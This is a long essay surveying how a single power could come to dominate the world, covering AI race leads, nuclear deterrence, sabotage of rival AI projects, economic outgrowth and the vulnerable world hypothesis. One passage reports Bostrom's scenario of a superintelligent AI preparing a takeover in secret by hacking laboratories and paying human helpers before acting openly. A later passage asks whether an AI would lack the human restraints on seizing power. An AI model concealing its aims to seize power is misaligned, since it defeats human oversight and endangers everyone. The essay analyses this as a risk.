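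Six races between the same two rivals are a small sample, and the leads range from one month to five years. The dates also mark a first success, which can come long before a useful arsenal. AI might spread faster than missiles did, because a rival that steals a trained model can copy it without building a factory. A large advantage in resources doesn't guarantee a lasting lead either. The United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, but according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), this has not produced a durable gap in capability.

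There is also evidence that a lead can be larger than outsiders think. In 1976 and 1978, academic researchers discovered two of the main ideas in public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. British government cryptographers had known both ideas since the early 1970s, but the public learned this only much later. Bostrom considers mathematical discoveries like these a closer match for AI than bombs and rockets, because the discoveries need no new physical infrastructure.

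### From capability to power

A project that was 8,000 times ahead in AI research would still have to turn that ability into power. Bostrom lists skills a superintelligence could use to do this, including strategy, hacking, persuasion, inventing technologies and earning money. In his takeover scenario, the AI prepares in secret, perhaps by hacking into automated laboratories or paying people to work for it. It acts openly only once it is strong enough not to need secrecy. The plan could fail if the physical preparations took long enough for someone to notice them.

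Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroyed their critical infrastructure, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or by building an impenetrable missile defence.

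Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence will provide a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid, even against nuclear deterrents.

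Disarming a nuclear power would require an extremely high success rate. If the leader destroyed 99 per cent of an adversary's thousand warheads, the remaining ten would be enough to destroy ten cities. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who report his view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), are less sure that anyone can know. They compare people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

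*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the necessary lead would be hard to get. It says that undermining an adversary's nuclear deterrent may take a swift and very substantial lead. It also discusses the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. If so, better AI would help a state design weapons and plan battles, but the state would still have to manufacture the weapons.

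The defender also has an easier task than the attacker. Wu (2022) points out in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, that rivals need only enough of a new technology to resist domination, which usually takes less time than achieving it. Even a submarine from the 1990s would deter an attack by a far more advanced state that couldn't find it. A 1.7-fold lead therefore looks far too small to be decisive, but no one knows how large a lead would be enough, or whether any would be.

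### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical case is the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bostrom says it may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. It could have built up its arsenal as fast as possible and threatened to destroy the industry behind any other country's nuclear programme, then carried out the threat if necessary. The philosopher and peace campaigner Bertrand Russell advocated a policy of this kind, as did von Neumann.

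The American government tried to negotiate instead. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had warned President Truman that without effective international control, an arms race would probably end in a "disaster of civilization", according to a history of the negotiations by Los Alamos National Laboratory. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal drafted a plan for such control in March 1946. In June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations.

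Under the Baruch Plan, an international agency would have controlled uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology everywhere, and the United States would have given up its monopoly. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that none of them could break the rules and then block the penalty. Stalin saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and he rejected the plan.

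The two sides also disagreed about the order of the steps. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, a post on LessWrong, says the Soviet Union would have had to accept intrusive inspections in return for a promise that the Americans would eventually give up their bombs. The Soviet counterproposal, which Andrei Gromyko presented the same month, put the destruction of existing bombs first. The two sides were still negotiating in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, was much weaker than the body the plan had proposed.

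Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the negotiations for lessons about later technologies. They found that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". For example, a government might back a plan because it expects a rival to reject it and take the blame.

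The American nuclear monopoly shows that a state with a large lead may not try to rule the world, but it is weaker evidence about what a state with a decisive advantage would do. The United States had only about ten bombs in 1946, and the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe. American leaders may have held back partly because they doubted they would win a war quickly. The Baruch Plan would not have created a full singleton, since the agency it proposed would have left taxes, borders and ordinary armies to national governments.

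American officials also misjudged how much time they had. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a 1949 intelligence report that put the most likely date of a Soviet bomb at mid-1953 and the earliest possible date at 1950. The Soviets tested a bomb only months after the report. The leaders of an AI project could likewise overestimate their lead and wait too long to use it.

### Why people hold back, and whether an AI would

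Bostrom gives several reasons why a human organisation with a decisive advantage might not use it to form a singleton. One is that people value each additional gain less as they get more. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it, and a state would not normally risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of ending up with ten times as much. Both bets break even on average, so an AI that valued every additional unit of resources equally would accept them if the odds were slightly better.

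People also follow rules that don't aim at getting as much as possible. They settle for an outcome that is good enough, refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, or act as they think a president or a general should. They also hesitate to take an unprecedented, irreversible step because they know that revolutions often don't produce what the revolutionaries promised. Bostrom thinks that an AI might not share these habits and that a superintelligence might be more certain of how such a step would turn out.

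People who seize power together also risk being betrayed by one another. Suppose 60 members of a group of 100 could seize power and exclude the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 could exclude the other 25, and 20 of those 35 could exclude the other 15. Anyone who joins the first plot might be a victim of a later one, so all 100 have a reason to uphold the existing rules. An AI that was a single unified agent would not have this problem.

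The last of Bostrom's reasons is the harm a takeover would do, and this reason could cease to apply to people as well as to AIs. Conquering the world with nuclear weapons in the 1940s would have caused almost unthinkable death and suffering. But a state with a large enough technological lead might be able to disarm every other country without killing anyone, or persuade most of their citizens to support a world government. Bostrom doubts that there would be a cogent moral objection to such persuasion if the aim was to benefit everyone and the government was fair and representative.

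An AI could lack the motives that restrain people, but these arguments don't establish that it would. Developers might train an AI to refuse to seize power, and conquest might interfere with some of the goals of a system that had many. An AI project might also lack unity. If it ran millions of copies of a model, whether they acted as one agent would depend on whether they had the same goals and trusted one another.

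If people stayed in control of the AI, their motives would still matter. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes ways a leading state could show that it would not abuse its position, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how its AI systems behave. But a government that expected to lose its advantage soon might use it out of fear of what the next leading state would do.

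### The first AGI project as a world government

*AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a project to build AGI might become a world government without setting out to conquer anyone. The note is a work in progress from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It assumes that developers can make an AI reliably follow instructions. The first project to build AGI would then have to decide whose instructions the AGI would follow. The most obvious choice would be the project's own governing board, which would by default control that AGI and every later system the project built.

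If a large enough intelligence explosion followed, the board would soon control a superintelligence. Forethought suggests that the project might then be able to automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. The project could also give power back, for example by publishing its models. Forethought calls it a *de facto* world government because the board would decide whether to do so.

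Three features of the explosion would affect how likely this is:

- **Speed.** The faster AI improves, the less time other powers have to catch up or interfere.
- **Scale.** The longer rapid progress lasts, the more capable the resulting superintelligence is.
- **Concentration.** The less the project depends on outsiders, such as foreign suppliers of chips, the fewer people can stop it by withholding what it needs.

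Forethought says no one yet knows how any of these would turn out. The argument also depends on the first project to reach AGI being the first to reach superintelligence, but a rival could overtake it between the two.

The chance that a technological lead becomes control of the world also depends on who runs the project. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because the company's own government has far more force and can monitor the company or take it over. A national project would not face that check, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips until it gave them access to its model. A consortium of governments would be harder to resist because it would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and it could include every country that the chip industry depends on.

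Forethought nevertheless argues that the possibility of a world government makes a consortium more desirable. If the project ruled the world, the worst outcome would be a dictatorship, and several governments with real control could oppose any one of them that became authoritarian. Forethought favours a coalition of democracies with a temporary constitution, to be renegotiated after a set number of years. Larger countries would have more votes, but each country's share would be fixed so that none could gain control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps by creating digital citizens.

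Outsiders would have good reason to fear such a project. Forethought expects that some might steal the model, attack the project's facilities, or neglect safety to catch up. It therefore wants members to share major benefits with other countries and credibly assure them that they will keep their sovereignty. That assurance would be hard to give, because a project that could disarm everyone could also break its promises.

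### Whether rivals would intervene first

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state would sabotage a rival's project before it reached superintelligence, because the state would be in danger whether the rival kept control of the AI or lost it. Every leading state could expect this treatment, so none would dare to attempt a monopoly on superintelligence. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

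A state could begin with espionage to find out what its rival was building. It could then turn to covert sabotage, using hackers or bribed insiders to tamper with the training data or make a model turn out worse than expected. If that failed, the state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the building. As a last resort, it could threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that cyberattacks would usually be enough.

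Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because they doubt it could protect itself. They expect China to notice such a project and act to stop it. No one can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would be hard to cool or to expand with more chips later. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction, and spies and hackers could still get in afterwards.

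Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, take deterrence by sabotage seriously but doubt that it would be stable. States would have to agree on which activities were forbidden and be able to detect them. A training run on many thousands of advanced chips is fairly easy to detect, but if a small amount of further training could make an existing model dangerous, rivals might have no warning. Rivals would also have to act within the *breakout time*, the time a state needs to exceed the permitted level in secret.

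Repeated sabotage might become less effective, since each side would repair the weaknesses the other had used. A threat also works only if leaders are willing to carry it out. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute note that past sabotage has typically happened in wartime, and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China.

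Rendall and colleagues give more reasons to doubt that a rival would strike. Its leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, or be unable to destroy the project. They would also be attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looked harmless. But if they could see an intelligence explosion under way, they might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, rather than let the other country gain a decisive advantage.

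*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that it would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, a rival that is falling behind has a strong reason to go to war before the leader builds it. The leader could avoid an attack if its rivals failed to notice the project, did not believe in the danger, or lacked the means or the will to act, but it cannot count on any of these.

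Speed would help the leader by giving rivals less time to respond. If the leading project's capability were doubling every week and a rival took a month to confirm a report and agree on a response, the project would be about 20 times as capable by the time the rival acted. Sabotage would be more likely to work before the explosion began, but at that stage a government would have to risk a war based on a forecast.

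## How one country or company could outgrow the world economy

A country with a lead in AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth, whereas using that lead to disarm its rivals might require starting a war. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson describes how the leading country might grow so much faster than the others that it ended up with more than 99 per cent of world output, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson calls the idea speculative and sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop it.

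### Growth that speeds up

When two economies grow by the same percentage each year, their relative size stays the same. If American output is eight times Britain's and both double every 30 years, American output will still be eight times Britain's in a century. To outgrow the world, a country has to keep growing at a faster rate than the rest of the world. Davidson argues that after AGI the largest economy could do this simply because it was the largest.

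Today a country can build more machines, but it can't manufacture the workers to run them. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, which pays for more labour. On its own, this loop would give fast but steady growth. But a bigger economy also does more research, which makes production more efficient, so each round of the loop should take less time than the last. The growth rate itself would then rise, which economists call *superexponential growth*. Davidson illustrates it with this equation:

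**Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)**

*Y₀* is the economy's output at the start, *t* is the time since then, and *k* is a constant. The economy's growth rate is always *k* times its output, so doubling its output doubles its growth rate.

Suppose two countries have outputs of 60 and 40, do not trade, and cannot copy each other's technology. If *k* is 1/1800 per year, the larger economy starts out growing at 3.3 per cent a year and the smaller at 2.2 per cent.

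| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 15 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 27 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 29.7 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller economy takes 15 years to reach the larger one's starting size, and it stays 15 years behind on the same curve. The larger economy's lead in output keeps growing even though its lead in time is constant, as with two AI projects three months apart.

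The equation makes the larger economy infinite in year 30, which is impossible, but the argument holds with much less growth than that. If one country's output is 50 per cent larger than another's and both grow at 3 per cent a year, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If both later speed up until output doubles every two years, and the leader is still 14 years ahead, it is ahead by seven doublings, so its output is 128 times the follower's.

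### How fast automated industry could grow

The argument therefore depends on whether output could double every couple of years. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that output in a fully automated economy could double about every year, even with no new technology. He starts from the American government's tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He then replaces the workers with robots and computer chips and uses a method devised by von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all this equipment could reproduce itself.

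The cost of the robots hardly affects how quickly output doubles. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. The limit on growth is how quickly factories, power stations and machine tools can produce more of the same. Allowing for construction time, output doubles in well under two years, or closer to two without fossil fuels. *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, a more technical account of the calculation, gives a doubling time of just over two years if robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected and factories run no harder than today.

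Growth would be slower at first, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machines that make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to double in about four years. He doubts that a chip shortage would hold growth back, but he has not studied the chip industry in detail, and its most advanced factories are among the hardest to copy.

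Yearly doubling is exponential growth, not superexponential, so a head start of a given length would multiply output by a fixed amount. Binder says that a two-year head start would mean four times the production. A country that began with a quarter of world output and quadrupled it before anyone else grew would have 57 per cent, and that share would hold once the others were growing at the same rate. It would need a head start of about eight years to reach 99 per cent.

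A country could also pull ahead by consuming less. In Binder's model, an economy that reinvests everything doubles in about 12 months, and one that reinvests half doubles in 20 months. If the two started at the same size, the first would be four times as large after five years and 16 times as large after ten. No country could reinvest everything, but the comparison supports a worry in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that authoritarian states might outgrow democracies because they can force citizens to save more.

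Most economists expect nothing like this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists that ended in February 2026. They gave a 14 per cent chance that by 2030 AI would outperform people at many tasks and robots would do nearly all industrial work faster than humans. Even in that case, their median forecast for American growth was 3.5 per cent a year, a rate that doubles output in 20 years. Their 80 per cent range for 2050 was wide, from 1 to 7 per cent. Their reasons for not expecting faster growth included the years it takes to build power plants and data centres, the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity, and the fact that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

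These reasons are weaker against Binder's calculation than they seem. He allows for construction time, and slow adoption would only delay the growth. No past economy could manufacture its own workers. The economists were also forecasting gross domestic product (GDP), the money value of output, while Binder counts physical goods. If robots made goods extremely cheap, a country could produce far more tanks and houses while its GDP grew only modestly.

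A more serious objection is that some work might be hard to automate and become a bottleneck, as Thorstad expects in AI research. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this idea to the whole economy, treating its tasks as links in a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link.

Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American history. If AI continues the usual pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060, when the last weak link is gone. The results are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti got their historical data on which tasks machines took over by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement".

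Binder replies that people freed from automated tasks could do the remaining ones. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. That is more than four doublings, enough for one country to pull far ahead of the others, though it assumes that displaced workers can do the tasks that remain. The economists' doubts are therefore good evidence against a sudden explosion in growth, but they do not rule out the slower one that Davidson's argument needs.

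### Trade and supply chains

The two countries in the example did not trade. Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. Suppose the country with an output of 40 faced three countries with outputs of 20 each. It would outgrow each of them if they did not trade, but if they traded with one another, they would form a bloc of 60 and outgrow the larger country.

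The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so it could not outgrow the world by cutting itself off, because the other three-quarters could form a bloc and grow faster. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must first have more than half of world output. He thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past that point, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold between 1500 and 1900. A similar rise in American output relative to the rest of the world's would take the American share to about 70 per cent. But Britain's share rose only from 1 per cent to 8, which is weak evidence that any country could pass 50.

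An alliance could start closer to the threshold. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent of world output, so the bloc would fall below half if Australia alone left.

Even a country with more than half of world output would depend on imports. For example, chipmaking needs machines from the Dutch company ASML that no American company can make, so if the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson replies that if ending trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of the world's total. The leader might also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

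That reply assumes the break would hurt everyone equally. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while the rest of the world's fell only from 40 to 20, the leader would lose its majority. If it kept its majority, the sacrifice might be short, because an economy that doubled every year would recover from a threefold loss in about 19 months. A country seeking dominance must therefore be willing to become poorer for a while and must depend less on its rivals than they depend on it.

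### Copying

Davidson finds *technological diffusion*, the spread of inventions from the leader to others, the most convincing objection. Followers can buy, copy or steal technologies that the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technologies. In AI, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training methods that American companies had developed. OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing that its results improved when it used more computing power to work out an answer.

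Secrecy would be hard to enforce. A company that sells access to its AI gives customers answers they can use to train a competing model, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. The leading country's companies would also compete to sell abroad. A sale benefits the buyer and the seller, but it also reveals something about the technology to the buyer's country. This weakens the leader's position, which the seller has no reason to consider. To prevent this, the government would have to block many profitable sales and accept a smaller economy in exchange for a larger share of the world economy.

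Davidson expects much of the new industry to grow outside the leading country. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are elsewhere, and AI is most valuable when combined with them. For example, workers in Germany might follow an American AI's instructions to make robots with the machines they already have, and those robots would build the next generation there. If several American AI companies competed for the work, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit.

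Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, thinks Davidson overrates this obstacle. If AI sped up progress in the leading country 100-fold, human engineers abroad would still need months to take a product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because AI systems rather than people would hold the secrets. At that speed, a six-month lead would be equivalent to 50 years of normal progress.

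Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, and that copying should speed up at least as much as inventing. Kokotajlo replied that this holds only if the followers' AI is about as good as the leader's. Davidson granted that it might not be in a fast intelligence explosion, since a six-month lead could give the leader a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking several times as fast. But he expects improvements in AI software to run out eventually, and followers would then catch up in AI. If building up automated industry took many more years, they could catch up in industry too.

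Kokotajlo and Binder disagree mainly about whether the leader could build most of the world's useful industry before losing its lead in AI. Kokotajlo thinks it could, and that even a country as small as Israel might do so with a six-month lead if no one attacked or blockaded it. Binder estimates that production would take several years to double for the first time, which would make six months far too short, but his estimate deliberately leaves out the new technology that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence to invent.

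Blocking diffusion would therefore take a determined and well-organised government unless progress was extremely fast. Davidson doubts that the United States would try to block diffusion to other democracies, since this would make Americans poorer and conflict with their values, though he thinks a small group that had seized the government might. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending the existing export controls on AI chips. A bloc led by China could do the same if China were ahead.

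### The risk of a second split

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world would set a precedent that just over half of its members could later follow against the others. As with Bostrom's plotters, the fear of being left out next might stop members from taking part.

Davidson does not think the fear of a later split would be decisive. Some members might accept the risk, or use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He puts more weight on shared ideology, since an alliance of democracies might doubt that anything as strong as ideology would later divide it. A single country has less to fear, because its government could stop half of the economy from breaking away. A bloc would need something equivalent to that government, or at least a commitment its members could trust.

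### Resources in space

An economic lead might also be temporary. Technology presumably has limits, and a leader that reached them would stop growing while the others caught up. Davidson suggests that a country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources that no one owns yet, above all the Sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth. If a country had 90 per cent of world output when large-scale construction in space became possible, and it took 90 per cent of the solar system's energy, the others would have only a tenth of the energy even if they matched its technology.

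In this version, a country claims space in proportion to the economy it already has, so expansion only preserves its dominance. Expansion could create dominance if the first to arrive could take nearly everything, so that a country with 60 per cent of world output ended up with more than 90 per cent of the solar system. Davidson thinks this is plausible but leaves the question open. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes one way it might happen, in which the leader builds huge solar farms in space or on the high seas and others find its presence hard to challenge, regardless of the law.

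Other countries would have strong reasons to object before the leader became unbeatable. The leader might reassure them with a binding promise to respect their sovereignty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space, but a treaty would restrain the leader only if someone could enforce it.

### A single company

Davidson also calls it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could outgrow everyone else. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by being the first to automate its research, then buying most of the world's AI chips or sabotaging its competitors. Because AI would be doing far more thinking than people, the company would then control almost all of the world's cognitive labour.

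It would then have to turn that advantage into physical industry before a competitor caught up. Davidson puts the rest of the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual world output, which is far too much to buy. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots and has nine months left before it loses its monopoly. If these can double themselves every month, nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion.

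The result depends heavily on the doubling time. With a doubling time of two months, the company would have about $23 trillion after nine months. With Binder's doubling time of one year, it would have $1.7 trillion. Davidson also estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AGI, so he thought the company would probably fall short. He now finds the scenario more plausible, because he decided that the relevant doubling time was the one after AI had finished rapidly improving its own software, when it would be much better at designing robots. The target may also be lower than $400 trillion, since much of the world's capital is of little use for building more factories.

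A company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped its rivals, because it has one management. But it would need help from companies such as ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and deal with a competitor. Kokotajlo thinks a company with superintelligence could avoid depending on these companies' cooperation by buying them, hiring away their staff or paying their suppliers. Davidson replied that it would take many months to reproduce what ASML has built up over years, even with the suppliers' help.

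The company's home government, which could take it over, is probably the bigger obstacle. The company would have to hold off regulators and courts while it built more industry than the rest of the world combined, and it could convert all of that industry to making weapons.

### Wealth without control

A country that outgrew the world would not yet be a singleton. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dictate to either, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country with an economy 100 times as large as all the others combined would be in the same position until it found a way to stop other countries' missiles.

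A country that outgrew the rest of the world could use its wealth to seek military dominance. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that having double a rival's GDP could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for such dominance. This can hold only if the richer country is further along the same path of growth. Applied to any two countries, the rule would wrongly put the United States more than a century ahead of Russia in weapons technology. It would better fit a country that had grown large by inventing things its rivals could not make. Such a country might also move enough people and industry into space to survive a nuclear attack.

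Rivals would probably have time to act before then, because building factories and power stations over several years would be much harder to hide than research in a data centre. It would also raise the same question of whether rivals would attack before the leader became too strong.

Even without that danger, a dominant bloc might not have a single agency at the top. If the United States and its allies produced 99 per cent of world output but remained separate governments, each with its own army, the world would still be multipolar. A single dominant country would not automatically control other countries' territory either. For example, its companies might own the robots in a German factory, but Germany could still tax them.

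## How a singleton could form by agreement or shared values

A dominant bloc of separate governments could become a singleton if its members agreed to create a single agency above them. Agreement could also produce a singleton in a world where no one was far ahead. Bostrom's examples suggest that a singleton might form through gradual political union, the convergence of all advanced cultures on the same values, or a moral code that rewards people for following it. None of these requires an intelligence explosion, or any AI. But powerful states rarely give up their freedom to act alone, so they would need a strong reason.

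### Problems that rival powers may be unable to solve

Bostrom's reason is that a world with many independent powers may be unable to solve certain problems, such as the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that eliminating all or most of them would have greatly reduced the danger and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Decades of effort brought only limited disarmament, because no one could enforce a treaty or make the two sides compromise.

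The Cold War is also evidence that rivals can survive without a world government. Scholars dispute how much luck they needed. Lundgren estimated in 2013 that the chance of avoiding nuclear war had been below 50 per cent, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought such a war was always very unlikely.

A race to settle space could waste far more than an arms race. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who travel to a star, build up an economy there and send out more ships. Whoever reaches an unclaimed star first gets it, because property rights are hard to enforce against ships moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonists who stop to build a lasting civilisation fall behind, so after enough generations the frontier belongs to the descendants of those who did whatever was necessary to stay there. Hanson compares the process to a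 wildfire that burns the easy fuel and leaves ash. On average, only one of the ships that leave a star at the very front survives to found another colony.

The model assumes that colonies act independently, and Hanson lists coordination among them as a subject for later research. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) says that our descendants' behavior will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. The waste might also be smaller than the wildfire comparison implies. Colonists who wanted rich and happy lives could expand at nearly full speed and enjoy the resources after the frontier had moved on. This works only if their descendants still want the same things after many generations at the frontier, which Hanson's model gives reason to doubt.

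A singleton could prevent the race to colonize space, but it would have to exist before the first ships left, because it might be impossible to catch them afterwards. There may be time to form one, since in the cases Hanson could solve, colonists who want to keep up with the frontier do not leave the solar system until economic growth slows.

Bostrom also worries about evolutionary competition. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, he imagines minds that can copy themselves, with those that only work multiplying fastest. Play, art and perhaps even consciousness could disappear if they stopped helping anyone to compete. A small advantage would be enough. Suppose 99 per cent of a population grows by 2 per cent a year, and the other 1 per cent only works and grows by 3 per cent. The pure workers would make up half the population after about 470 years and 99 per cent after about 940.

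A government could cancel that advantage with a tax, but a country that did so alone would grow more slowly than its neighbours. A singleton could apply the tax everywhere. It is much less certain that evolution would take this direction. Bostrom claims only that there is no firm reason to expect evolution to go well.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Arms races and evolution give people years or centuries to respond, but the *vulnerable world hypothesis* also covers inventions that might give them only days. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

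Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. If anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, physicists would keep rediscovering the method, and no government could confiscate all the glass.

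The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People and states also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By "devastation", Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

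He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Example | Cause of the disaster | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb | A few people want mass destruction | Extremely effective policing in every country |
| 2a | Whoever strikes first in a nuclear war survives | Each state fears that the other will strike | Global governance |
| 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real one | A great many people each gain by doing a little harm | Global governance that makes every state act |
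| 0 | A physics experiment destroys the planet | Scientists overlook a hidden danger | More careful risk assessment |

Type 1 requires the most reliable policing. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. If each could destroy a city, about eight cities would be lost even if police stopped 99.9 per cent of them. If each could release a disease that killed billions, police would have to stop every one of them, and a single country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger all the others.

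Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings in real time. If it detects something suspicious, an officer watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

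The global authority would need to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction and control the most dangerous technologies. It could leave everything else to national governments. It would meet most of the conditions for a singleton, since it could overrule any state on matters of survival, but it might not control taxes or borders. The hypothesis doesn't favour agreement over force, since Bostrom notes that one superpower strong enough to impose protective measures on everyone else would theoretically be enough.

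He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says his paper does not weigh the benefits of surveillance and global governance against their dangers, which include helping despots to suppress rebellion. He argues for acting early because treaties and surveillance systems take years to build, while a black ball might come with only hours or days of warning. One compromise would be to build the system in advance, leave most of it switched off, and require permission from several independent bodies before anyone could use it.

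Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable, and warns against relying too much on governance. Defences improve as well as weapons, so the danger depends on which improves faster, and the metaphor of drawing inventions from an urn doesn't show which does. The hypothesis gives states a reason to prepare for a dangerous invention, but a weaker reason to create a world authority now, because no one knows whether such an invention is possible or what kind of authority would protect against it.

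### Political union

States that wanted such an authority could build it gradually. They might begin with trade treaties, then accept a common court, and later pool their taxes and armed forces. Bostrom expects support to grow if the problems become more obvious, and he thinks a catastrophe could speed this up. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars.

A union becomes a singleton only when it can stop its members from leaving. The League of Nations had 58 members at its largest but no army, and it could not stop Japan, Germany and Italy from leaving in the 1930s. The European Union has its own laws and court, but Britain left in 2020 under a procedure in the EU's own treaties. The United States fought a civil war in the 1860s to keep eleven states from seceding. A worldwide EU would not be a singleton as long as its members had their own armies and the right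 to leave, because it could not prevent threats to its own authority.

To become a singleton, a world union would need every nuclear power to give up its independent arsenal while it was still free to refuse. Small steps may build the trust this takes, but they also let states stop early, with the benefits of free trade and common courts, and keep their missiles. Britain and France kept separate nuclear arsenals throughout their 47 years together in the same union.

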